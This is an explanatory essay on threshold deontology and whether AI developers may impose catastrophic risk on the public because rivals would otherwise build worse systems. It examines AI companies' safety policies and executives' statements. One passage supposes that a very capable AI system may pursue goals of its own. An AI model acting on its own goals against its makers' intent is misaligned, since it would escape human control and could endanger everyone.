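# Threshold Deontology and the Argument for Imposing AI Risk to Avert a Greater One

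## What is a right against being put at risk, and when might it give way?

Threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology, is the view in moral philosophy that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would lead to a better result, but that the prohibition lapses once the harm from respecting it passes some level. The view bears on a current dispute about artificial intelligence. Some developers and governments accept that advanced AI endangers everyone, but say they must build it because a less careful company or a rival state would otherwise build it first. Whether this "race argument" succeeds depends on what people may demand of those who put them in danger, and on what could override that demand.

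Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the model GPT-5. In Altman's case, nobody can state the probability of catastrophe, and eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. The driver also asks the passengers first, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks these differences oblige Altman to show more restraint than the driver.

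The comparison is less one-sided on the stakes than on consent because, as Häggström grants, the benefits of a powerful AI system are also far greater than five minutes saved. It also omits the concern that matters most to defenders of the race, that someone else may impose a greater risk if they hold back. If a drunk stranger would otherwise seize the wheel and try the jump at a 5% risk of death, the passengers might tell the driver to go now at 1%, though they would probably ask first whether they could get out of the car.

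### Constraints, rights and infringements

A constraint is a moral rule against doing something to a person even when it would produce a better outcome. The standard example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar uses such cases to distinguish two families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome, and permit it only if no alternative has a better one. Deontologists hold that people have rights, that others owe them matching duties, and that the duty not to harm is more demanding than the duty to help. They therefore hold that the surgeon may not kill the healthy person.

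Constraints can also apply where nobody is certain to die. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would then have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion, or vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Venting means ten expected deaths and sending the repairman means 0.9, so a manager who only minimises expected deaths would send him. Hansson argues that a rational manager may refuse to do so, because the order would be unfair to the repairman and infringe his rights.

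To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate a right is to infringe it without sufficient justification. The philosopher David McCarthy illustrates the difference with a man who suddenly falls ill and can save his life only by taking a drug from someone else's stockpile, with no time to ask. He infringes the owner's right, but most people would say that he does not violate it. Absolutism is the view that some constraints may never be overridden, whatever the consequences. An absolutist about all rights would leave the sick man to die because, as Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, such an absolutist would have to call every infringement a violation.

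A person's right against risk imposition is a claim that others not expose them to a serious chance of harm without their consent or an adequate justification. Exposing someone without consent infringes the right, and doing so without an adequate justification as well violates it. Smith argues that an act can infringe this right even if the risk never materialises and seems to leave the person exactly as before. In Smith's example of Russian roulette, A puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and B sleeps through it. No amount of fun for A could justify the act, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state could punish A for it. Smith takes these as signs that A has infringed a right of B's.

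Legal theorists disagree about whether exposure to risk is itself a harm. Claire Finkelstein thinks it is, and Stephen Perry denies it. If a quarter of the workers who breathe a toxin will fall ill, Perry argues, the 25% figure reflects ignorance about which of them are susceptible and is not part of any one worker's condition. But he agrees that the exposure can infringe a right, because people have an interest in the security of their more basic interests, as *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) explains. On either account, people can object before any disaster happens, and with a risk of extinction they could not object afterward.

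### Which risks count

It is hard to define a right against being put at risk that does not forbid ordinary activities. Making toast creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbour, which Smith estimates at no more than one in billions. Driving through a town raises the residents' chance of being run over. A right against every such risk would forbid driving, and Hansson concludes that it would make human society impossible. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how slight the probability of a rights-violating harm could be and still violate the right, and there is still no agreed answer.

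The simplest proposal is that only risks above some fixed probability count. Nozick pointed out that in the natural rights tradition, stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. Since the tradition sets no minimum size of harm, it has no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability. Smith adds a version of Russian roulette in which A first picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of them loaded. B's chance of death is then below one in 500,000, so a limit set at that level would permit the game, though hardly anyone would. A limit on each person's risk also lets a risk-taker avoid infringing rights by spreading the risk over more people. Suppose a factory owner can dump a chemical in a pond, giving one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or in a river, giving each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance. If the limit lies between those figures, only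 dumping in the pond infringes anyone's right, though dumping in the river carries a nearly two-in-three chance of harming somebody.

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would not raise the puzzle about the river. Everyone would die together, so a 10% chance of extinction is a 10% chance of death for each person, however many people there are. Hansson reports that the usual proposals for a lethal risk too small to worry about are one in 100,000 and one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He adds that these are the levels people do accept, which may not be the levels they ought to accept. Häggström puts current AI risk "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", at least a thousand times the highest of those limits. That is his own judgement and others dispute it, but even a much lower estimate would exceed the limits. The computer scientist Scott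 Aaronson has named 2% as the chance of extinction he would tolerate for AI's benefits, which include protection from other threats to humanity. He calls such a number a person's "Faust parameter". His is two hundred times one in 10,000. Häggström also warns against applying the number to each new model separately. At 2% per release, the chance of survival falls below 50% by the thirty-fifth release.

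McCarthy prefers to keep the right against every risk, however small, and to say that good enough reasons make many infringements permissible. This deals with the river case, which now involves a million infringements to the pond's one. But if making toast infringes the neighbours' rights and is still permissible, then a wish for toast outweighs a right, and rights start to look weak. Steigleder builds the justification into the right itself: nobody may expose others to risks of relevant harm "without sufficient reasons". He also recognises a right to act, within limits, in ways that put others at risk. This right takes priority where a general ban on such acts would cripple everyone's freedom, but the imposer must produce the reasons where a general permission would damage people's well-being. On McCarthy's version, unlike Steigleder's, a justified risk still infringes a right, so the imposer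 may owe something afterwards, such as an apology or compensation, though compensation is no use after an extinction. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers the view that rights are not absolute but that every infringement creates a duty to compensate. Holm finds that this view has serious practical problems, and concludes that a right against risk may not survive without an adequate account of the level at which risk begins to matter.

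Smith's own solution changes the meaning of "risk" by considering normality as well as probability. The less special explanation a harm would need if it happened, the more normal it is. If B dies at Russian roulette, the death needs no special explanation, whatever the number of revolvers. If B dies because A made toast, something unusual must have happened, such as a gas leak or a fire from faulty wiring. Smith proposes that people have a right against harms that would be a normal result of the act. For AI, the question is then whether a catastrophe would be a normal result of how the system is built, rather than how probable it is. Häggström holds that a very capable system may pursue goals of its own unless its makers ensure otherwise, and that they do not yet know how. If he is right, a catastrophe would need no further explanation, and building the system is closer to playing Russian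 roulette than to making toast. Someone who thinks present safety methods basically work would expect a disaster to have a specific cause, like the faulty wiring.

On another view, a person's right against risk gives way to a fair practice of mutual risk that benefits that person. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly everyone gains from the roads. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, similarly argues against the legal philosopher John Oberdiek that it may be too strict to condemn imposing risk so readily when the risks are reciprocal and the benefits widely shared. The reviewer's examples are driving and walking down a street, though the reviewer allows that pedestrians who never drive have a stronger complaint. Nearly everyone is in the position of those pedestrians with advanced AI, because a few companies and states create the danger and the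 people who bear it impose no comparable risk in return. A defender of imposing AI risk could still appeal to benefits for all, but would have to show that those benefits will reach the people who bear the risk.

One school of libertarians would excuse the developer altogether, because they hold that a person's rights forbid only aggression. The economist Murray Rothbard insisted that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" to count as aggression. Pointing a pistol at someone meets that test but creating a risk of accident does not, and Walter Block, a follower of Rothbard, has defended nuclear power and flights over other people's houses on that ground. An unintended AI disaster at some unknown future date would seem not to count as aggression either, and a developer who accepted this would need no argument about rivals. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects that such a principle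 treats risk as all or nothing. It sets no level at which an accidental danger becomes aggression, so it appears to permit someone to run a 90% chance of blowing up the street by mistake. Few people would accept that on their own street, and the view is a weak basis for exposing the whole world to a serious chance of death.

### Why individual consent does not settle the matter

The taxi driver can avoid all these puzzles by asking the three passengers for their consent, which each of them can refuse. Häggström concludes that an AI company could not do the same. If every person on Earth holds a veto, one refusal stops the project, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made societies rich. If some smaller number can approve the project, those who refused bear the risk anyway, and the company does not have their informed consent in the medical sense. The closest parallel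 he finds is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate, which also affects virtually everyone.

Hansson argues that if everyday risks required actual consent, you could forbid me to drive in your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke adds to my health risks. He calls the result a "society of stalemates". A defender of the race might appeal instead to hypothetical consent and say that people would agree to the risk if they understood how much worse the alternative was. Hansson doubts that this helps, because people follow different rules for choosing under uncertainty, some far more cautious than others, and nobody has shown that they would converge on one.

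So an AI company does not necessarily wrong billions of people just because they have not agreed to the risk, since otherwise every power station would wrong people too. But without their agreement, the company cannot use the easiest defence, which is that they consented. Häggström still thinks that the companies need collective consent through democratic politics, which is a separate requirement with its own difficulties. The company must justify the risk to each individual in some other way, and the justification considered here is that a rival would be worse.

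### The race argument in seven premises

Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the motives that may drive AI companies, along with each company's belief that humanity is better off if that company gets there first. He remarks that explaining conduct does not automatically excuse it. For the thought about rivals to excuse the companies' conduct, it has to be developed into a lesser-evil justification, which defends endangering people on the ground that doing so prevents a much greater harm.

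How much such a defence can achieve depends on the moral theory behind it. Suppose a developer's participation would cut the total chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19%, and nothing else would do better. A consequentialist who cares only about that chance must say that the developer ought to build, since by Lazar's definition any other choice would be wrong. An absolutist who counts building as a breach of an absolute constraint will refuse even if the total would fall to 1%, and will say that the rival is responsible for its own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* traces this response to Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Not every absolutist has to reject building. Alan Gewirth, whom Steigleder cites, framed his absolute right as one against becoming the intended victim of a project to kill, and AI developers do not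 intend anyone's death. A threshold deontologist would uphold the constraint when the gain is one percentage point but let it give way when the gain is large enough. In the encyclopedia's example, a person may not torture an innocent to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies between those numbers, though its exact location is disputed.

For a threshold deontologist, then, the race argument runs as follows.

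1. People hold a right against risk imposition.
2. Building the AI infringes that right, because it exposes people to a serious chance of catastrophe without their consent.
3. If this actor abstains, a worse one will build the AI anyway and impose the same risk or a greater one. This is the replacement claim.
4. Taking part lowers the total danger. The averted risk, meaning the amount by which this actor's participation lowers the chance of catastrophe from others, exceeds the imposed risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe from its own AI.
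5. The reduction is large enough to pass the threshold at which the right gives way.
6. No less harmful way of averting the greater danger exists. This is the necessity condition, and the obvious challenge to it is capability restraint: coordinated or enforced limits on how far or how fast anyone develops advanced AI.
7. This actor may make the judgement on behalf of everyone it endangers.

If all seven premises are true, the actor infringes people's rights without violating them. A developer who rejects either of the first two premises needs no lesser-evil justification. Rothbard's followers, for example, might reject the second. A developer who says publicly that the technology could kill everyone has in effect accepted the second premise and needs to argue for the other five.

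Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse, but an example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Suppose a reckless rival, left alone, would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe. A careful company joins in, with a 5% chance that its own system causes one, and its lead cuts the rival's chance to 8%. If the two risks are independent, the total is about 13%, so participation has lowered the risk. If the lead cuts the rival's chance only to 17%, the total rises to about 21%. The replacement claim is still true in that case, because the rival is just as reckless and would have gone ahead without the company.

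## Who says that building dangerous AI is the lesser evil, and in what words?

The most detailed version of the race argument by an AI company comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks below acceptable levels. The policy matched each level of capability with safeguards. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

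This promise worked much like a constraint, because it limited the danger the company could create even if going further would have had better results. But the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A threshold deontologist could accept such an exception. In October 2024 the company added a much wider one, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic's reason was that it would then be adding little risk of its own.

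### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general promise to pause. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. Anthropic argues that society cares about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused to improve its safety while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now says that its earlier policy did not account for what other developers did, which overlooks the 2024 exception.

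Anthropic claims that a lone pause "could" make the world less safe. The race argument needs the stronger claim that the total danger is in fact lower if the company takes part. Anthropic adds that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though it looks likely enough to prepare for. The quoted phrase may mean only that no developer has yet paused alone while others went ahead, in which case nobody has seen what would happen. Or it may mean that Anthropic had not yet had to choose between adequate safeguards and its place in the race. Either way, the company was preparing a defence for later use and was not claiming in July 2026 that such an emergency justified the models it had already built.

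Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced Version 3.0. Its tests could not settle whether a model had passed a danger threshold. For example, Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Finally, the strictest standards might be impossible for any company to meet alone, and the research institute RAND had called the highest of them "currently not possible".

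None of these reasons justifies going ahead by itself. Anthropic had previously applied the safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, and the earlier policy required a company that could not build the safeguards to pause. A company that cannot make AI safe enough alone can justify building it anyway only by adding the premise that others will build it regardless.

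Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter as thezvi, gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before breaking the promise in practice. He argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people had relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it made it harder to build trust between companies and with governments. If he is right, the change also creates a problem for the race argument, because developers who do not trust one another will find it harder to agree on capability restraint, the obvious alternative to racing.

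### When Anthropic would and would not hold back

An appendix to Version 3.4 lists what Anthropic will do in light of its competitors' behaviour. The main commitments concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because AI is automating the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic then sets out three scenarios.

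- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will require a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay as long as that takes.
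- A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's commitments to delay cover the situations where the race argument would fail anyway. A company with no close rival has no greater danger to avert, and a company whose rivals are all careful cannot argue that a worse actor would take its place. Anthropic has not committed to delay when it is in a close race with at least one competitor that cannot show its AI to be safe, however dangerous Anthropic's own model might be.

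Anthropic amended the policy in April 2026 to make clear that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, and the July text adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the listed scenarios. In November it did pause general releases of new advanced models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But Anthropic is also free to carry on, so the public can demand less of it than under the old promise.

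Uncertainty also favours going ahead. The commitments to delay apply only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. In many cases it expects to lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and it will then use its best judgement. A right against risk imposition instead puts the burden of proof on those who endanger others. On Steigleder's account, for instance, they must give sufficient reasons, and not knowing whether a rival is careless is a poor reason for endangering everyone.

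Version 3.4 also contains rules for using the race argument in public. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the risk from the whole industry is high and the company defends going ahead partly by what it calls a marginal risk analysis, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe any benefits of continuing. It must also report what it did to warn the public and to press for regulation. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

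Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes the replacement claim, and comes close to assuming that nobody could restrain the other developers. A developer can also be much safer than its rivals and still raise the total risk. The required account of benefits could include evidence that Anthropic's participation reduces the risk from other developers' AI by more than its own AI adds, but under the definition it doesn't have to.

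These provisions may already apply. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), on the Swedish news site Techkoll, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy. The article also cites a claim by CASRAI, a research administration organisation, that Anthropic's stock market filing first described the company's threshold for greatly accelerated AI development as one it "may imminently meet", and that by 10 November the wording was "has met". The article is weak evidence because it relies on second-hand reports and was written by an AI system, though a human reviewed it. If it is correct, Anthropic has a highly capable model by its own definition, and any duty to delay now depends on what it knows about its competitors.

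### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, included a competitor clause. OpenAI might lower its own requirements if it could rigorously confirm that another developer had released a system with a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

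OpenAI thus had to confirm that a careless release had happened, whereas under Version 3.4 Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence that its competitors are either far behind or careful. But a lesser-evil justification requires that the dangerous act prevent something worse, and OpenAI required only that lowering its safeguards not make matters meaningfully worse, which is closer to arguing that the harm will happen anyway.

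Google DeepMind gave a different reason in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too, because those safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers use them. For instance, guarding one model against theft achieves little if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one from a competitor. This may be a reason not to spend money on a particular safeguard, but it does not show that building the model lowers the danger, and Google DeepMind did not claim that it did.

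### Three views from inside Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument in its barest form in November 2025, when he explained why he was joining Anthropic. He put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he held that its benefits do not justify a risk of that size. He therefore rejects the defence that Aaronson's Faust parameter expresses, on which the benefits of AI could be worth some chance of extinction. The only viable justification he saw was that someone else would probably build the technology anyway. If that turned out to be false, or if Anthropic's participation did not help, he would have nothing left to justify the risk.

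Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives reasons for building AI besides competition with rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Someone who accepts that estimate can rely much less on the race argument than Carlsmith does, because there is less risk to justify.

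Amodei adds that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". The race argument alone would not support stopping. If careful developers cannot build AI safely, careless ones cannot either, and the danger from them remains. The race argument implies that Anthropic should continue if its participation would still reduce that danger a little. Perhaps Amodei thinks that a company with no safe method would have nothing useful to contribute. Otherwise, he is describing a limit on the risks Anthropic may impose, whatever its rivals do, and its revised policy no longer contains that kind of constraint.

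Amodei also thinks Anthropic reduces the total risk by adopting responsible practices, which competitors copy because they want to attract the same staff and customers. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that this influence works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that Anthropic could exert some of this influence from behind, which weakens the case for being at the frontier. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy makes sense only if competent management and moderate caution can bring the risks down to an acceptable level. He thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

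Others doubt that Anthropic means what it says. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, accuses the company's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that AI able to build itself is their competitive advantage. Techkoll, which reports the accusation, notes that the claim about investors is Tegmark's own. Even if it were true, Anthropic could make money and still reduce the danger by taking part. But investors' interests are a reason to want independent evidence that Anthropic makes the world safer.

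Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic and, according to thezvi, advocated for the changes in Version 3.0, describes the race differently from the company's policy. He says that some developers want to go fast, and denies that everyone wishes to go slowly and continues only because the others do. This makes the replacement claim more plausible, since a developer that wants to go fast will not slow down just because Anthropic pauses. It also makes "collective action problem" a poor description, because in a true collective action problem a company can offer to slow down if the others do and expect at least some interest. If Karnofsky is right, often no one will accept such an offer, and anyone who wants capability restraint will have to look for ways to enforce it.

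### A careless company or a hostile state

These texts describe two different dangers, often close together. In the company version of the argument, the danger is a careless competitor. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's description of its work as a "calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", safety-focused developers should be at the frontier instead of developers who care less about safety. The introduction to Version 3.4 makes the same argument and does not mention hostile states.

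The state version of the argument concerns a rival government. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". When asked in May 2025 whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control. In America's AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House said the United States had to win a race for global dominance that would bring the winner economic and military advantages.

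Vance's answer can support a lesser-evil justification, because he was discussing a scenario in which American AI had itself become dangerous. The White House's argument for winning is harder to read that way, because it presents advanced AI as a prize. The White House has not admitted to endangering people, so it offers no excuse for doing so.

In the company version, the developer risks the same harm it hopes to prevent, a catastrophe caused by unsafe AI, so anyone who knew the probabilities could compare the two risks directly. In the state version, the state hopes to prevent domination by an authoritarian government, which could happen even if that government's AI worked exactly as intended. Suppose an American project carries a 10% chance of extinction and lowers the chance of lasting authoritarian rule over the world from 30% to 10%. If only expected harm matters, the project is worth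 the risk only to someone who thinks such rule would be at least half as bad as extinction. Better forecasting would not settle that question, and the people exposed to the risk would disagree about it.

The two versions also support different actors. The company version supports a particular developer, if it is more careful than those it might displace. The state version supports having some capable developer in a democratic country. It gives little support to Anthropic in particular, because if Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with China. A company that cites China therefore also has to argue that its own contribution to the American lead matters, or fall back on the claim that it is safer than its American competitors.

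The alternatives to racing also depend on which competitor one fears. An American law could restrain a careless American company but not the Chinese government, so someone worried about careless competitors has a reason to support domestic limits. Someone worried about China may oppose those limits unless they preserve the American lead or China accepts similar ones. Amodei tries to address both concerns by proposing that democratic countries limit the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

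### The missing premises

The table compares three of these texts with the premises of the race argument. The Amodei column covers the case against stopping in his November essay, and the OpenAI column covers the company's competitor clause from April 2025.

| Premise | Anthropic, Version 3.4 | Amodei, November 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People have a right against risk imposition | Omits | Omits | Omits |
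| 2. Building exposes people to serious danger without consent | Assumes the danger, omits consent | Asserts serious risks, says they can become very small, omits consent | Assumes the danger, omits consent |
| 3. A worse actor will build it anyway | Assumes | Assumes | Requires confirmation |
| 4. Taking part lowers the total danger | Asserts as a possibility | Asserts | Requires only no meaningful increase |
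| 5. The reduction passes the threshold | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| 6. No less harmful way exists | Assumes in part, but prefers oversight of all developers | Asserts that a pause is infeasible, but proposes slowing down | Omits |
| 7. This actor may decide for everyone | Assumes, with approval by board and trust | Assumes for now, but calls for legislation | Assumes |

The premises about rights and the threshold are missing from all three columns, and Anthropic's stated aim helps explain why. The company wants its models to do more good than harm "from the perspective of the world at large". Someone who judges only by total good and harm needs neither premise. A developer that accepted that people have a right not to be put at risk would have to say how large a reduction in risk overrides that right, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says this.

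## How bad must the alternative be before a right is overridden?

Philosophers usually study thresholds using cases with known outcomes, because risk raises difficulties of its own. Anthony Ellis built a series of such cases in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, the draft of an article he published in 1992. Terrorists hold hostages and will kill them all unless you murder one innocent person. In Act 1 you murder one person to save one, in Act 2 you murder one to save two, and so on up to Act 400. A consequentialist who counts only deaths approves of every act from Act 2 onward, and an absolutist about murder approves of none. A threshold deontologist condemns the first few acts and accepts the last ones, so the murder must become permissible somewhere in the series.

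Ellis quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who gave the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to override the prohibition on murder. Someone who accepts that figure still has to decide how many lives would have to be saved to justify killing two people, or breaking one person's arm, and the answer depends on the form of the threshold.

### Three forms of threshold

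Suppose an act does harm D and averts harm A, both counted in lives. The simplest threshold is a fixed amount T, so that the act is permissible if A − D ≥ T. If T is 49, you may kill one person to save fifty, as in Nagel's example. But you may also kill a million people to save 1,000,049, and hardly anyone who thinks fifty lives must be saved to justify one killing would accept a million killings for a net gain of 49 lives. A fixed threshold is also too strict about lesser wrongs. With T at 49, you could not break a stranger's arm to save forty people.

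A ratio avoids both results. The act is permissible if A ≥ k × D. If k is 50, killing one person still requires saving fifty, but killing a million requires saving fifty million. If a broken arm counts as a hundredth of a death, you may break one to save a single life, because 50 × 0.01 is only half a life. A ratio is hard to meet when the act itself would be a catastrophe. With k at 50, nobody could justify killing more than about 157 million people by saving others now alive, because too few others would be left to save. Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina, legal scholars who want to build moral constraints into cost-benefit analysis, discuss both fixed amounts and ratios.

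The ratio still measures a wrong only by the harm it does. If a landlord secretly reads a tenant's letters and no harm follows, D is zero, and any benefit would justify the intrusion. In the third form, the threshold rises with the gravity of the infringement, g, and the act is permissible if A ≥ T(g). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "sliding scale threshold deontology" and says that it should take less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. With invented numbers, T might be fifty lives for a killing, half a life for a broken arm, and one broken arm for reading the letters.

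One killing can also be a graver wrong than another. In a case that Judith Jarvis Thomson and others made famous, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people think you may turn it, though they would condemn the surgeon who kills for organs. One common explanation is that the surgeon uses the victim's body to save the others, whereas turning the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty. An AI developer does not need anyone's death to achieve its purpose either, so it might claim a lower threshold than the surgeon's. But according to the encyclopedia, permission to redirect a trolley does not extend to setting one in motion towards the one worker. A developer who builds a dangerous system creates a new danger, so it cannot simply assume that saving five lives would justify causing one death,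 as in the trolley case.

Moderate deontologists must also say how to reason once an act has passed the threshold. Suppose one plan kills one person and saves 60, and another kills two and saves 62. If ordinary consequentialism applies past the threshold, the second plan is better because it leaves one more person alive. If each killing must still save at least 50 people, the second killing is wrong because it saves only two more. Under that requirement, a developer with a good case for building one dangerous AI system could not use the same case to justify every further danger that brings a small net gain.

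### Which harms count

Adding up the harm averted assumes that every harm counts, which the philosopher Samantha Brennan denies. Cook (2017) sets out and criticises her account in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*. Brennan requires a certain total to be at stake before anyone may infringe a right, but she restricts what can contribute to it. Each person's stake must reach some minimum, so no number of minor headaches could help to justify a murder. At least one of the people who benefit must also have as much to lose as the victim.

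Cook objects that the second restriction has strange effects. Suppose that removing one person's arm would save a million other people's thumbs. On Brennan's account, removing the arm is wrong however many thumbs are at risk, because no single beneficiary would lose as much as an arm. But if another person's arm is also at risk, the million thumbs can count. Cook thinks that preventing headaches or saving thumbs always provides some reason to act, even if it could never justify a murder by itself. He suggests that most of his criticism also applies to Thomson, who similarly limits what can count towards overriding a right.

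Their disagreement affects which benefits a developer may cite. If AI would raise incomes or cure minor ailments, Brennan could exclude those gains from the case for endangering lives, while Cook would let them add a little. Both would count the deaths a rival's AI would cause. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander, a critic of thresholds, also describes them in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) as concerned especially with averting horrible consequences rather than making people quite well off. A moderate deontologist therefore has reason to take the race argument, which appeals to averting a catastrophe, more seriously than an argument from prosperity.

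### Is the moderate view still deontology?

A ratio gives the same verdicts as a weighted form of consequentialism. Suppose someone tries to minimise total harm, but counts each death they cause fifty times and each death they fail to prevent once. They will kill D people to prevent A deaths whenever A is greater than 50 × D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the economist Amartya Sen, suggests that sliding scale thresholds as a whole may be equivalent to this kind of consequentialism.

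Saul Smilansky argued in 2003 that moderate deontology is not really deontology. He imagines terrorists who will destroy a major city unless the authorities punish an innocent person. Punishing that person might be right, but he thinks nobody could decide to do it *as a deontologist*. Shelly Kagan classifies anyone who accepts some constraints as a deontologist, but Smilansky would call someone a pluralist if they let constraints prevail in some conflicts and consequences in others.

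Cook answers that the moderate view gives constraints far more weight than consequences. If it takes fifty deaths to justify one killing, constraints have roughly fifty times the weight of consequences, and a moderate will agree with an absolutist in almost every real decision. He concedes that someone who weighted the two at 70 to 30, or 80 to 20, would find it harder to reject Smilansky's description. Cook also holds that the constraint still applies once the threshold is reached. Someone who tortures an innocent person to save a city from torture has done the right thing overall, but has still wronged that person and should apologise or make amends.

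Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, supports this second point by comparing two rescuers. Claudia saves 10,000 lives by giving away a million dollars, which she will hardly miss. Janik faces a bomb that will kill 10,001 people unless he kills a bystander inside whom someone has hidden the detonator. Both save a net 10,000 lives. We would admire Claudia for acting with enthusiasm, but would worry about Janik if he felt the same way. Johnson argues that he should feel what Stephen de Wijze calls "tragic-remorse", which combines guilt and anguish with the knowledge that the act was necessary. Unlike Cook, she does not call the killing wrong in any sense. She thinks the remorse shows that the constraint still applies to Janik, and that he can still respect the person he kills.

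Johnson allows that consequentialists might explain the same reactions, so the comparison does not prove that the two views are different. But the race argument can succeed under either view. Cook's concession about weights matters more. A weighting of 80 to 20 amounts to four lives saved for every life taken, and a developer who claims to avert four times the harm it does may have a good argument. But that argument would weigh harms against benefits, and few people would think it describes a right that gives way only in an extreme emergency.

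### One more person in danger

Alexander's objections start from the thought that, under a sharp threshold, one life can decide whether a killing is permissible. Suppose the threshold is 50 lives, and 49 people will die unless you kill an innocent person. Killing that person is forbidden. But if you drag a passer-by into the danger, 50 lives are at stake and the killing becomes permissible. You then kill the innocent person, and all 50 survive, including the passer-by.

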